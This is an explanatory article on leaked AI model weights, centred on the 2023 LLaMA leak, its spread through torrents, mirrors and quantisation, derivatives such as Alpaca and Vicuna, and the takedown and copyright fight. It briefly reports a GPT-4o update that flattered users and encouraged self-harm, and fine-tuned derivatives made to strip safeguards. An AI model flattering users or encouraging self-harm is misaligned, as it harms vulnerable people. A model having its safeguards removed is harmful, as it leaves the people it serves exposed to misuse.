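# Leaked AI model weights and the limits of enforcement after release

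## What model weights are and what recalling them would take

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A developer sets them through training, in which software runs the model on an enormous number of examples and makes small adjustments to the numbers until the outputs improve. For leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files, ordinary software and enough hardware can run the model.

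Some developers keep the files private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them for anyone to download, and the model then has open weights. The common phrase "open source" usually overstates what is released, since most of these developers hold back the training data and code. A leak is publication without the developer's permission. The best-known case is LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, the owner of Facebook, whose files spread online in March 2023. A leak can happen without a break-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research on AI risks, reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, more than two years after the LLaMA leak.

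Leaked or published weights are easy to copy, and nobody has a way to get every copy back. Companies have sent legal demands, hosting sites have deleted files, and legislators have looked at bans on possessing particular models. Others would rather act earlier by controlling the companies that train models, the chips they use, or the networks that carry the files. Critics worry about how much power this would give to whoever holds that control.

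### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or another provider, and users send requests and get answers without the weights ever leaving those computers. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, limit how many requests a customer sends, close an account, change the safeguards or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading access to models by capability, lists these controls and notes that a developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy.

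*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models.

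The distinction between hosted models and released weights is somewhat blurred. Some hosted services let customers train the model further on their own data, and researchers have used this to remove safeguards, but the provider can still shut the service down.

A downloaded copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original because it is the same sequence of bits, and running the model doesn't change the weights. Using a copy also takes no special skill. Hugging Face's documentation page *Loading models* shows how to load a model's weights with a single line of code.

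A copy of the weights also sends nothing back to the developer. Hugging Face's preferred file format, safetensors, holds numbers and no code. The older pickle format can carry code, a known security hole, but converting the file would remove any reporting mechanism a developer hid there. Developers can try to build watermarks or fingerprints into the weights themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe several such methods and say they are harder to sustain in open models than in hosted ones. Even a durable fingerprint only helps an investigator who already has a suspect copy, and it doesn't show where the other copies are.

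The developer's inability to see how copies are used is also one of the main attractions of open weights. NTIA, the US government agency for telecommunications policy, observed in a 2024 report that hospitals and banks can run an open-weight model without showing their data to its developer.

After release, the developer's remaining control is mostly legal, through a licence that can forbid certain uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that this is very effective, citing the allegation that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it.

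### How big the files are

The size of a set of weights follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers count weights as "parameters", so a 65-billion-parameter model has about 65 billion weights. A byte has eight bits, so at 16 bits each, a common precision for published models, the weights take up 65 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 130 billion bytes, or 130 GB. At 4 bits each, they take up 32.5 GB.

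Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software rounds every weight to one of 16 levels. To keep the rounding errors small, it divides the weights into blocks, typically of 32, and stores a few extra numbers for each block that set the spacing between levels. These extra numbers make real files larger than the formula gives.

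The largest LLaMA model offers a convenient check on the formula. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives its exact size, 65.2 billion parameters, and an independent uploader, TheBloke, published quantised copies at many sizes in *LLaMA-65B-GGUF*. The table compares some of those files with the formula.

| Nominal bits per weight | Size by the formula | TheBloke's file | Bits per weight in practice | TheBloke's verdict on quality |
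|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.2 GB | 69.4 GB | 8.5 | extremely low loss |
| 5 | 40.8 GB | 46.2 GB | 5.7 | very low loss |
| 4 | 32.6 GB | 39.4 GB | 4.8 | balanced, recommended |
| 2 | 16.3 GB | 27.0 GB | 3.3 | significant loss |

Reducing a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 lowers its quality only modestly. The *quantize* documentation page for llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers, includes an older table of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In a simple 4-bit format, perplexity rose from 5.91 to 6.16, about 4%, for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and by 2.5% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The smaller model also produced text more than twice as fast at 4 bits.

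A model that took 2,048 specialised processors about three weeks to train has weights that fit on a cheap memory stick. The recommended 4-bit file takes under an hour to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Quantisation also changes the file's bytes, so a site that checks for a forbidden file by its exact digital fingerprint will miss the quantised version.

### How copies multiply

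A quantised file is one kind of derivative, a model made by changing another model's weights. Other derivatives come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, or from merging the weights of several models. All of these methods take far less money and skill than training from scratch. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, found that roughly two in five downloads were of derivatives: 21% were of fine-tuned models, 16% of models with continued general training and 4% of quantised models.

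Some derivatives are made to disable the developer's safeguards, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. Only one person needs the skill to do it, because everyone else can download the result. If a recall collected every copy of the original but not the derivatives, most of the model's abilities would remain in circulation.

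The simplest way to distribute copies is through a host, a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub that stores model files and lets visitors download them. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can send the host a takedown notice demanding that it remove material. But anyone who has already downloaded the files can put up a mirror, a second copy on another server, perhaps in another country, and the copyright owner then has to start again.

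Torrents let people share model weights without relying on a single host that could be taken down. A torrent file doesn't contain the weights. It describes the files and usually gives the address of a tracker, a server that helps downloaders find one another. Downloaders then exchange pieces of the weights, so each becomes a source for others. Shutting down the tracker does not necessarily stop this, since modern torrent programs can find other downloaders without one. Developers can also use torrents to release their own models, as NTIA notes the French company Mistral AI did with Mixtral 8x7B.

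### Recall and reduction

A demand to "take a model down" can mean recall, which is removing every copy from use, or reduction, which is making copies harder to find or use while accepting that some will remain. A policy can fail at recall and still do well at reduction, so it matters which goal its supporters have in mind.

A small calculation shows how hard recall is. Suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy, and that some mixture of court orders, threats and appeals gets each of them to delete it with probability 0.99. That is probably generous. If the holders act independently, the chance that no copy survives is

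0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. On average ten copies survive. For even odds of a complete recall, each holder would have to delete with a probability of about 0.9993.

This result assumes that holders act independently, meaning that whether one complies has no bearing on whether another does. Actual holders are not like that. Suppose all 1,000 kept their copies with a single storage company, which either deletes everything or deletes nothing. The chance of complete recall would then be 0.99, the highest possible, because the chance that everyone deletes can never exceed the chance that any one person does. If instead 990 holders always comply and ten never do, the average rate of deletion is still 99%, but the chance of complete recall is zero. A leak looks more like this last case, since the people who would go to some trouble to keep a controversial model are also the most likely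 to ignore a letter telling them to delete it.

The calculation also understates the difficulty of enforcement in other ways. It requires a complete list of holders, which nobody has for a torrent. It doesn't account for the ten remaining holders, any one of whom could upload the files again the next day. It also depends on the enforcer being able to tell who has deleted the files.

Cryptographers have studied whether someone can prove that they deleted data. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, explained that the recipient of an encrypted message cannot prove this with ordinary data, because they can always copy the data first. Kundu and Tan (2020), in *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion*, noted that a deletion certificate can show at most that the holder deleted one copy, a limit that also applies to model weights.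 Both papers get around the problem by encoding the message in quantum states, which in general cannot be copied. These schemes do not help with leaked weights, because they protect a message that the recipient has not yet been able to read, and someone who has run a model already has its weights in readable form.

The imaginary campaign almost certainly failed as a recall, but it did much better as a reduction, destroying about 990 of 1,000 copies. How much that helps depends on which users are the concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removal by hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. It gives no figure for either group. GitHub similarly said in a comment to NTIA that even for material posted publicly, "the default state is obscurity", and that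 wide availability depends on platforms that help people find it.

A model's size also affects enforcement. NTIA expects large or heavily used models to run more often in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive legal demands. Cutting the number of copies by 99% could prevent a lot of harm if the concern is thousands of people making abusive images, but ten surviving copies are about as bad as a thousand if the concern is one competent group planning an attack.

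### Where anyone can still act

Once weights are public, the law or the developer can try to act on four kinds of people or firms:

- The uploader, who published the files and may face a lawsuit or prosecution, though neither touches copies already made.
- The host, which can delete files from its site and block new uploads of them.
- The holder, who has a copy and may receive an order to delete it that nobody can verify.
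- The user, who runs the model and whom the law can punish for the harm done with it.

Upstream control means control that applies before copies exist, or away from the copies themselves. It has other targets:

- The developer, who decides what to train, how well to guard the weights and whether to publish them.
- The chip maker, whose processors developers need for training and users need for running large models.
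- The network, meaning the companies that carry the data and could in principle block or watch large transfers.

Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy a model as the main remaining points of control after release, and they want much of the protective work done before training starts, for example by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. One of the two organisations behind their framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself, so the proposal can hardly be attributed to opponents of openness. Still, a company choosing to do safety work earlier is very different from a government requiring it, or from controls on chips and networks that would also affect people who never released anything.

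Does the failure of recall push control upstream, onto developers, chips and networks? And should it?

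## The LLaMA leak of March 2023 and how the files spread

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company said it would grant access case by case, partly to prevent misuse. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply, and the licence ruled out commercial use. The code for running the models was public, so the application process restricted access only to the weights.

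Applicants filled in a Google form, and Meta emailed a download link to those it approved. On their code page, Touvron and colleagues told applicants to paste this link into a short script that downloaded the files. After that, little except the licence kept recipients from sharing the files.

Vetting of this kind has to work for every single recipient. Suppose a developer sends weights to 1,000 people, each of whom has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

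1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

The number of recipients is unclear, and two US senators later asked Meta for it. The weights stayed restricted for about a week.

### The torrent on 4chan

The leak began on 4chan, an anonymous message board, when a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent in a thread where people tried out role-playing chatbots. The Verge, in *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), dated the first post to 3 March. Analytics India Magazine, in *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, dated it to Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March.

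Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page for LLaMA to "save bandwidth". GitHub lets anyone propose a change to a public project, and the proposal put the link in front of the people most likely to be looking for LLaMA. It also included Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the approval process. A second proposal offered a torrent with another set of weights.

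Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who spoke to The Verge, compared the leaked files with the ones Meta distributed and found that they matched. Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still thought its release strategy struck the right balance. According to the Vice article *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

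Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the result combined the drawbacks of open and closed release. He told CyberScoop, in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, that the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who went looking for it. That was a fair description of the first few days, when users had to know about the torrent, wait for it to download and own expensive hardware, but all three obstacles quickly shrank.

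### Presser's shortcut

The long download time was the first obstacle to disappear. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, told The Verge, in an interview he later published in full, that he had started the torrent but it was going to take more than 16 hours. He got impatient and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the download link Meta had emailed to whoever leaked the model. (The link was unique to that applicant, so Meta could also use it to trace the leaker.) The link still worked, and Presser began downloading LLaMA directly from Meta's servers.

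He put the link into a script that anyone could run with one command and announced it on Twitter. For the next couple of hours, people downloaded the leaked model from Meta itself, at Meta's expense and much faster than through the torrent.

Presser told The Verge that the link delivered 220 MB per second and that he could start experimenting within about 30 minutes. Readers can check these figures because he listed the size of every file on his project page, *llama-dl*. The four models totaled about 235 GB. The largest was 130.6 GB, as expected for 65.2 billion weights at 16 bits each. The table shows how long all four take to download at the speeds Presser gave and those calculated from his timed runs.

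| Route | Speed | Time for 235 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Torrent, as of 4 March | 11 MB/s | 5.9 hours |
| Meta's link, peak speed | 220 MB/s | 18 minutes |
| Meta's link, average speed by Presser's estimate | 120 MB/s | 33 minutes |
| Meta's link, timed run | 203 MB/s | 19 minutes |
| Presser's own mirror, timed run | 40 MB/s | 98 minutes |

The two figures from the interview don't quite match, because the download would have taken 18 minutes at a steady 220 MB per second. They do match if 220 was the peak and 120 the average, as Presser wrote on the project page. But the same page also lists a download time of 19 minutes and 21 seconds, which implies an average of about 203 MB per second, so he may have downloaded the set twice at different speeds. The claim still holds up well enough, since someone with a fast server could get all four models in roughly 20 to 35 minutes. A home user with a connection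 of 100 megabits per second would have needed over five hours.

Meta disabled the link within about two hours of Presser's announcement. It was around two in the morning, and Presser was at a party. He had more or less accepted that it was over when he realised he could host the files himself.

Storage companies usually charge for each gigabyte that leaves their servers, and Presser estimated that distributing a popular model would normally cost thousands of dollars. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had launched a storage service, R2, that didn't charge this fee. Presser copied everything to R2 and pointed his script at the new location. He remembered this taking 90 minutes, but in his notes on the project page he recorded the closure at 2:43 and the finished mirror at 3:58, 75 minutes later.

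Presser's announcement had drawn more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models, but he had no count.

The mirror also strengthened the torrent, because anyone who downloaded the files from the mirror, which was faster, could then share them through the torrent. A torrent carries a digital fingerprint of each piece of the files. When Presser opened his downloaded folder in a torrent program, the program matched the pieces to their fingerprints and began sharing them at once.

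Meta quickly closed the link, the only step entirely within its power. This interrupted the fast route for one to two hours but did not affect the torrent. Presser, who was not neutral, had already written on his page that "The torrent isn't going anywhere" when Meta began sending takedown notices to sites that hosted the files.

### From servers to laptops

At first, people who had the files also needed powerful hardware to use them. Analytics India Magazine reported that even the smallest model needed close to 30 GB of GPU memory. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version at all.

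Early users also thought the output was bad. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's sample code, which let the model repeat itself. By 7 March he had posted settings that produced much better results from the same weights. Users Meta had not intended to have the model were now fixing its software for one another.

Quantisation solved much of the hardware problem. *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) reports that by 9 March, about a week after the original leak, there were instructions for running a 4-bit LLaMA on graphics cards with as little as 6 GB of memory. The 4-bit weights were already circulating in their own torrents, and a revised torrent followed on 11 March.

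On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran the quantised models on an ordinary processor. In the project's first description, *llama.cpp* (2023), he wrote that it "was hacked in an evening" and that he had no idea whether it worked correctly.

In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison described running the 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop that night and the 13-billion one the next morning. Stable Diffusion is an image generator whose open release in 2022 set off a similar burst of tinkering. Reducing the weights to 4 bits each shrank the smaller model from 13.5 GB to 4 GB and the larger from 26 GB to just under 8 GB.

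Within three days other people had the smallest model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and on a Pixel 6 phone. These were stunts. The Raspberry Pi needed about ten seconds for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a paragraph of 100 tokens would have taken about 17 minutes. Laptops mattered more because many people owned one that could run the smaller models at a useful speed. Hardware therefore contained the leak for only about a week, at least for those models.

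### Alpaca and its withdrawn demo

LLaMA could continue a piece of text, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. In *Alpaca*, published on 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University trained it to follow instructions. They started with 175 examples of instructions and answers written by people, and used them to prompt text-davinci-003, a hosted OpenAI model, to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the generated examples, which took three hours on eight rented processors and cost less than $100.

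Five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The team was surprised that spending $600 on a small model had brought it so close, but it called the evaluation preliminary, and five students grading single answers can't show that the two models were equally good.

Nothing in Stanford's account suggests that the team used a leaked copy. They thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA, kept to its non-commercial terms, and asked the company for guidance before publishing Alpaca's weights. Alpaca would probably have existed without the leak, but the leak let more people repeat the work. Stanford published its training data and recipe, so anyone with the torrent could skip the $500 step of producing the data and pay only for the fine-tuning.

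The team also released a public demo, with a filter for harmful content and a watermark in the output, and took it down on 21 March. The Stanford Daily, in *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), quoted the reasons as "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters", and noted that the code remained public. The demo was a hosted model, so Stanford could withdraw it immediately. Taori and colleagues had already said that people could get around both safeguards once the weights were released, or if they trained a similar model themselves.

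Alpaca had also used output from OpenAI, whose terms forbade using it to develop competing models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, doubted that the company could do much about this. In a post quoted in The Decoder's article *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, he wrote that if OpenAI won in court against people who sold such imitations, the imitations would go up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

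### Vicuna and publishing only the differences

LMSYS, a group of students and academics from several universities, released the next well-known derivative, Vicuna, on 30 March. According to *Vicuna* (2023), the group fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Training cost about $300. LMSYS had GPT-4 grade both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The group called this test "fun and non-scientific" and reported that Vicuna struggled with basic mathematics.

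LMSYS wanted other people to have Vicuna, but Meta's licence did not let it hand out LLaMA, and a fine-tuned model is mostly the original with small changes. So for the first versions it published only the changes. For every weight in the model, LMSYS subtracted the original value from the new one:

difference = Vicuna weight − LLaMA weight

A user who already had LLaMA could reverse this:

Vicuna weight = LLaMA weight + difference

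LMSYS published the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which it said on the page for FastChat, its software project, was "to comply with the LLaMA model license". If a weight was 0.40 in LLaMA and 0.43 in Vicuna, the published file held 0.03. The file has one such number for every weight, so it is as large as the model at the same precision. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warned users that the file would not work as a model until they added it to the original weights.

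The method was meant to let Meta keep control over who got LLaMA. Researchers whom Meta had approved could rebuild Vicuna by adding the file LMSYS released to the original LLaMA weights, and the file would be useless to anyone else. By the end of March, however, people without approval could download the original weights from a torrent, and a leaked copy worked just as well as an authorised one. The method kept LMSYS from distributing Meta's weights itself, but it could not keep Vicuna from people who lacked permission.

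Other people soon applied the delta (the set of differences from LLaMA's weights) so that users didn't have to. One Hugging Face user posted a full Vicuna, described as the "complete model with delta patch applied". *Update README.md*, by thawani, proposed adding instructions to install it with two commands and start it with a third. On 22 June, according to FastChat, LMSYS itself switched from deltas to complete weights, although that version was still based on the first LLaMA.

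### A memo from inside Google

On 4 May the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher that treated the LLaMA leak as a turning point for the whole industry. The memo was titled *We Have No Moat*, a moat being an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Willison's *Leaked Google document* (2023) repeats the explanation that an anonymous person had shared the memo on a public chat server. SemiAnalysis said that it had verified the document, that the memo represented one employee's opinion, and that the firm disagreed with it.

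*Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, a memo published by SemiAnalysis, dated the change to the beginning of March, when the LLaMA leak gave open-source developers "their first really capable foundation model", meaning a general model that others can build on. Its author predicted that customers would not pay for a restricted model if free ones were about as good, and recommended that Google learn from outside developers and take small models more seriously, because people could improve them faster.

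The memo is useful evidence that a well-placed competitor thought the leak mattered and noticed how fast outsiders were building on LLaMA. Its claims about quality are less well supported, because the comparisons available at the time were ones like Alpaca's, which five of its authors graded, and Vicuna's, which another language model graded. The memo's author was also worried about Google's business, so a development the author saw as bad could still benefit nearly everyone else.

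### The senators' letter

On 6 June, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They argued that a company can adapt a centralised model when people abuse it, but that an open model, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". They also discussed the case for openness at some length, writing that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating the field.

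The senators argued more convincingly that Meta should have known the LLaMA files would get out. On that view, a developer that sends weights to many outsiders should prepare as if it were publishing them. Their accusation that Meta distributed LLaMA in an "unrestrained and permissive" way was weaker, because people had to apply for access.

Most of the letter's nine questions followed from this argument. The senators asked what risks Meta had assessed before the release, how it had vetted researchers, what safeguards it had built in during training, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers. In the second question, the main one about copies already in circulation, they asked what Meta had done to limit the damage and track the model's use, including any takedown notices. They did not ask Meta to get the files back. They took it as given that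 recall had failed and focused on what developers should do before a release.

Others had expected this within days of the leak. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a newsletter quoted by CyberScoop that policy discussions tended "towards control" of both the spread of models and the computers used to train them. Anthropic sold access to hosted models and so stood to gain from limits on open ones, though this doesn't make his observation wrong.

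Supporters of open models sharply criticised the letter, and VentureBeat interviewed several of them. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, but did not consider its release an unacceptable risk. He thought it was often better to regulate how models are used than whether they are available. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw the letter as intimidation. He expected lawmakers to pressure the platforms that host open models next, which could restrict open source without formal regulation.

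Manning also pointed out that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had just released a better model, with 40 billion parameters. He concluded that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference to the spread of language models. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, asked whether the US government would tell the Emirates to keep its model private. Rules for American developers might not be enough if developers in other countries can release comparable models.

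### Predicted and documented misuse

People began predicting harm as soon as the files leaked. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, quoted by The Verge, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". CyberScoop suggested that people could fine-tune LLaMA to write malware or explain how to make explosives. Willison, though thrilled by the technology, listed romance scams and automated radicalisation among the dangers. Even Presser could imagine a system that phoned grandparents all day and tricked them into revealing their bank details, though he expected the benefits to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one.

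The misuse that the senators could document three months later was deceptive but much less serious than cybercrime. Their letter cited a press report that people had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app.

The senators also said that LLaMA would write a message asking a person for money while posing as their son, which ChatGPT refused to do. This shows that the model could help a fraudster, but not whether any fraudster used it. They also wrote that Stanford had taken Alpaca down because it gave incorrect information and troubling responses. Stanford itself cited costs and weak filters, and it took down a demo on its own servers.

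Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers whom The Verge quoted that March, noted that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time, but that there didn't seem to be any documented cases. They were writing about language models in general, only days after the leak, so their point was more about past warnings than about LLaMA. Presser made a similar point about GPT-2, an OpenAI model that some people had called dangerous in 2019 and hardly anyone worried about four years later.

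Misuse is also hard to detect. A scammer who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer, and the victim sees only a well-written email. Small-scale fraud with LLaMA could easily have happened without anyone tracing it to the model. A large wave of attacks would have been harder to miss, but it would still have been difficult to separate LLaMA's share from that of ChatGPT and other tools. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a large anti-spam system, told VentureBeat that spammers had much cheaper methods and wouldn't bother with language models. Prakash also ran a company that built open models, and his claim seems likely to hold only until the models got cheaper.

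The early evidence is therefore consistent with modest harm from a model that was weak even by 2023 standards. We can infer little from it about the effects of leaking a far more capable model.

### How newer models overtook the leaked one

Biderman had worried that the leak would damage trust between companies and researchers and "make it harder for people to release things." Meta instead widened access with Llama 2, which it released in July 2023 in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. On the model's code page, *Llama 2*, Meta wrote that the weights were open to individuals, researchers and "businesses of all sizes". Users still had to accept a licence and request a download link. The links expired after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads, which would have ended Presser's trick fairly soon but would not have stopped a torrent of the complete files.

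By then people had little reason to use the leaked model. The better model from the Emirates had come out about three months after the leak, and Llama 2 had followed within five months of the leak, on terms that businesses could accept. LMSYS moved Vicuna to Llama 2 on 1 August. Willison had guessed on 11 March that people would build on something else, and that LLaMA would serve as proof that local models were feasible.

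Copies of the first LLaMA stayed online. In November 2024, Hugging Face still hosted *LLaMA-7B-HF*, a page where Neko-Institute-of-Science offered a converted version of the model and a torrent link for all four sizes. By November 2026, Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family on a laptop, and few people had any reason to want LLaMA. Meta therefore lost little by failing to recall it. But LLaMA had become obsolete because anyone could now download a better model, which was less comforting for people who feared misuse.

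## Meta's takedown notices and the copyright status of weights

Within days of the leak, Meta started asking websites to delete LLaMA. It used a procedure in US copyright law that gets hosts to remove material quickly, usually without a lawsuit. But the procedure is for copyright owners, and it is doubtful whether model weights can be copyrighted.

### How a takedown notice works

The DMCA's safe harbour protects a host from liability for copyright infringement in what its users upload, as long as the host follows the law's rules for handling complaints. Without this protection, a single claim can carry damages of up to $150,000, according to GitHub's guide to the law. A host therefore risks little by removing a file after a complaint, even if the file is lawful, and possibly a lot by leaving it up.

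On GitHub, where users keep their projects in folders called repositories, the procedure goes like this:

1. The copyright owner sends a notice identifying the work and the address of the copy. The sender swears, under penalty of perjury, to be acting for the owner.
2. GitHub checks that the notice is complete, but doesn't judge who is right. If the complaint covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If it covers only some of the files, the user gets about one business day to change them.
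3. The user can reply with a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
4. GitHub forwards the counter-notice to the owner and waits 10 to 14 days. If the owner sues the user in that time, the material stays down. Otherwise GitHub puts it back.

According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, users who file a counter-notice must give their name, address and telephone number and agree that a US federal court can hear the case, even if they live abroad. This rules out a counter-notice for anyone who wants to stay anonymous, such as the person who posted LLaMA on 4chan.

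Takedown notices depend on a host that controls the file and has something to lose by refusing. A torrent has no such host. A copyright owner can ask a website to delete its link to the torrent, but can stop the people sharing the files only by tracing each one through an internet address and suing, often in another country. A copy on a private disk is even harder to remove, because nobody but the person holding it can see that it exists.

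The procedure also covers only copyright complaints, so a developer can't use it on the ground that a model is dangerous, though a host may have its own rules about dangerous models. If copyright doesn't cover weights, developers lose their quickest legal way to get a leaked model off a website.

### The requests to Hugging Face and GitHub

On 6 March 2023, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of LLaMA that users had uploaded, and Hugging Face complied. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, posted one of the resulting messages and warned people not to upload the weights. Vice attributed the message to GitHub, probably by mistake, since Delangue ran Hugging Face and the message was about a "published model", which is what Hugging Face hosts. The removals did not keep LLaMA off the site permanently, as a converted copy was there in November 2024.

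Two weeks later Meta turned to GitHub, where a company called OpSec Online filed a takedown notice on its behalf (Meta, 2023). The notice is dated 20 March, and GitHub published it the next day. The wording appears to come from a form written for films. OpSec accused GitHub of "facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of Meta's property, which "no one is authorized to exhibit". To identify the copyrighted work, OpSec linked to Meta's announcement of LLaMA. It listed one address as infringing, the project page for llama-dl, where Shawn Presser had posted his fast download script.

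That address apparently hosted no weights. An archived copy of shawwn's repository from early March contains only a page of explanation and a script that fetched the models from Presser's mirror on Cloudflare's servers. A later directory entry for shawwn's project also describes a script that downloads the weights from elsewhere.

The notice could still be proper, because the DMCA also has a takedown rule for services that link to infringing material. But disabling the script only made LLaMA harder to find and did not remove any of the files. Anyone who had already saved the script could keep using it as long as the Cloudflare mirror stayed up. A notice to Cloudflare would have targeted the weights themselves.

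GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, the original and 402 forks (users' own copies). It normally leaves forks alone unless the copyright owner lists them, but it makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the owner swears to having reviewed a representative number of forks and to believing that all or most of them infringe. OpSec included that statement in the notice.

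Disabling 403 repositories with one email removes many copies, but it also risks hitting people who did nothing wrong. When the source code of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code leaked, the company's takedown request removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations from GitHub. Anthropic then cut the request to 96, saying it had reached more accounts than intended. The risk was probably smaller with llama-dl, since most people who fork a short script have little reason to change it.

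### The counter-notice

A draft counter-notice for llama-dl, dated 31 March 2023, circulated online. A chatbot seems to have written it, since above the text is an instruction to draft a reply arguing that copyright doesn't cover neural networks trained on public data, and the name and address fields are still blank. Its four arguments vary widely in quality.

One argument against Meta's ownership of the weights is that most of LLaMA's training data was in the public domain. This confuses data that anyone can read with data that nobody owns. A novel on a public website is still under copyright. Even if all the data had been free to use, that alone wouldn't rule out a copyright in the weights, since a new translation of Homer has a copyright although the original has none.

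The second argument is that models learn facts and ideas, which copyright does not protect. But the wording of an encyclopedia is protected even though the facts in it are not. The argument works only if the weights also contain no original expression of Meta's own.

The third argument relies on the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't cover an expression if the idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways. The doctrine fits weights poorly, because much the same model can be written down in a great many ways. Two training runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights and about the same abilities. But which weights result is a matter of chance and not of anyone's choice. That hurts Meta's position and supports the fourth argument, that weights are the functional product of a mathematical process and not a creative work. Legal scholars have since made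 a more careful version of this fourth argument.

Someone did file a counter-notice, though it is unclear whether they used this draft. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider article, the affected user argued that the material did not qualify for copyright. GitHub restored it, and Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. The directory entry for llama-dl lists it as a GitHub project about three years after its creation, which fits this account but is weak evidence by itself.

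The restoration didn't settle any copyright question, because GitHub puts material back whenever the owner doesn't sue in time, whatever the merits. Meta may have decided that a script for an ageing model wasn't worth a lawsuit. It may also have preferred not to ask a judge whether weights can be copyrighted, since companies can keep sending notices while the question is open but might not be able to after a loss. The fast takedown procedure therefore works only until an uploader replies with a real name and address. After that, the developer has to be ready to go to court.

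### Can anyone own the copyright in weights?

US copyright covers original works of authorship but not procedures or methods of operation. Hard work and expense don't make a work original. In Feist v. Rural (1991), the Supreme Court refused copyright to the alphabetical listings in a telephone directory, despite the effort of collecting them. The cost of training a model therefore doesn't support a copyright claim to its weights.

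Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that weights are "largely not copyrightable". They describe weights as, in effect, the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs, which would make them functional rather than expressive. Elsewhere in the article they are less certain, writing that it is "far from clear" what legal rights companies have in their weights.

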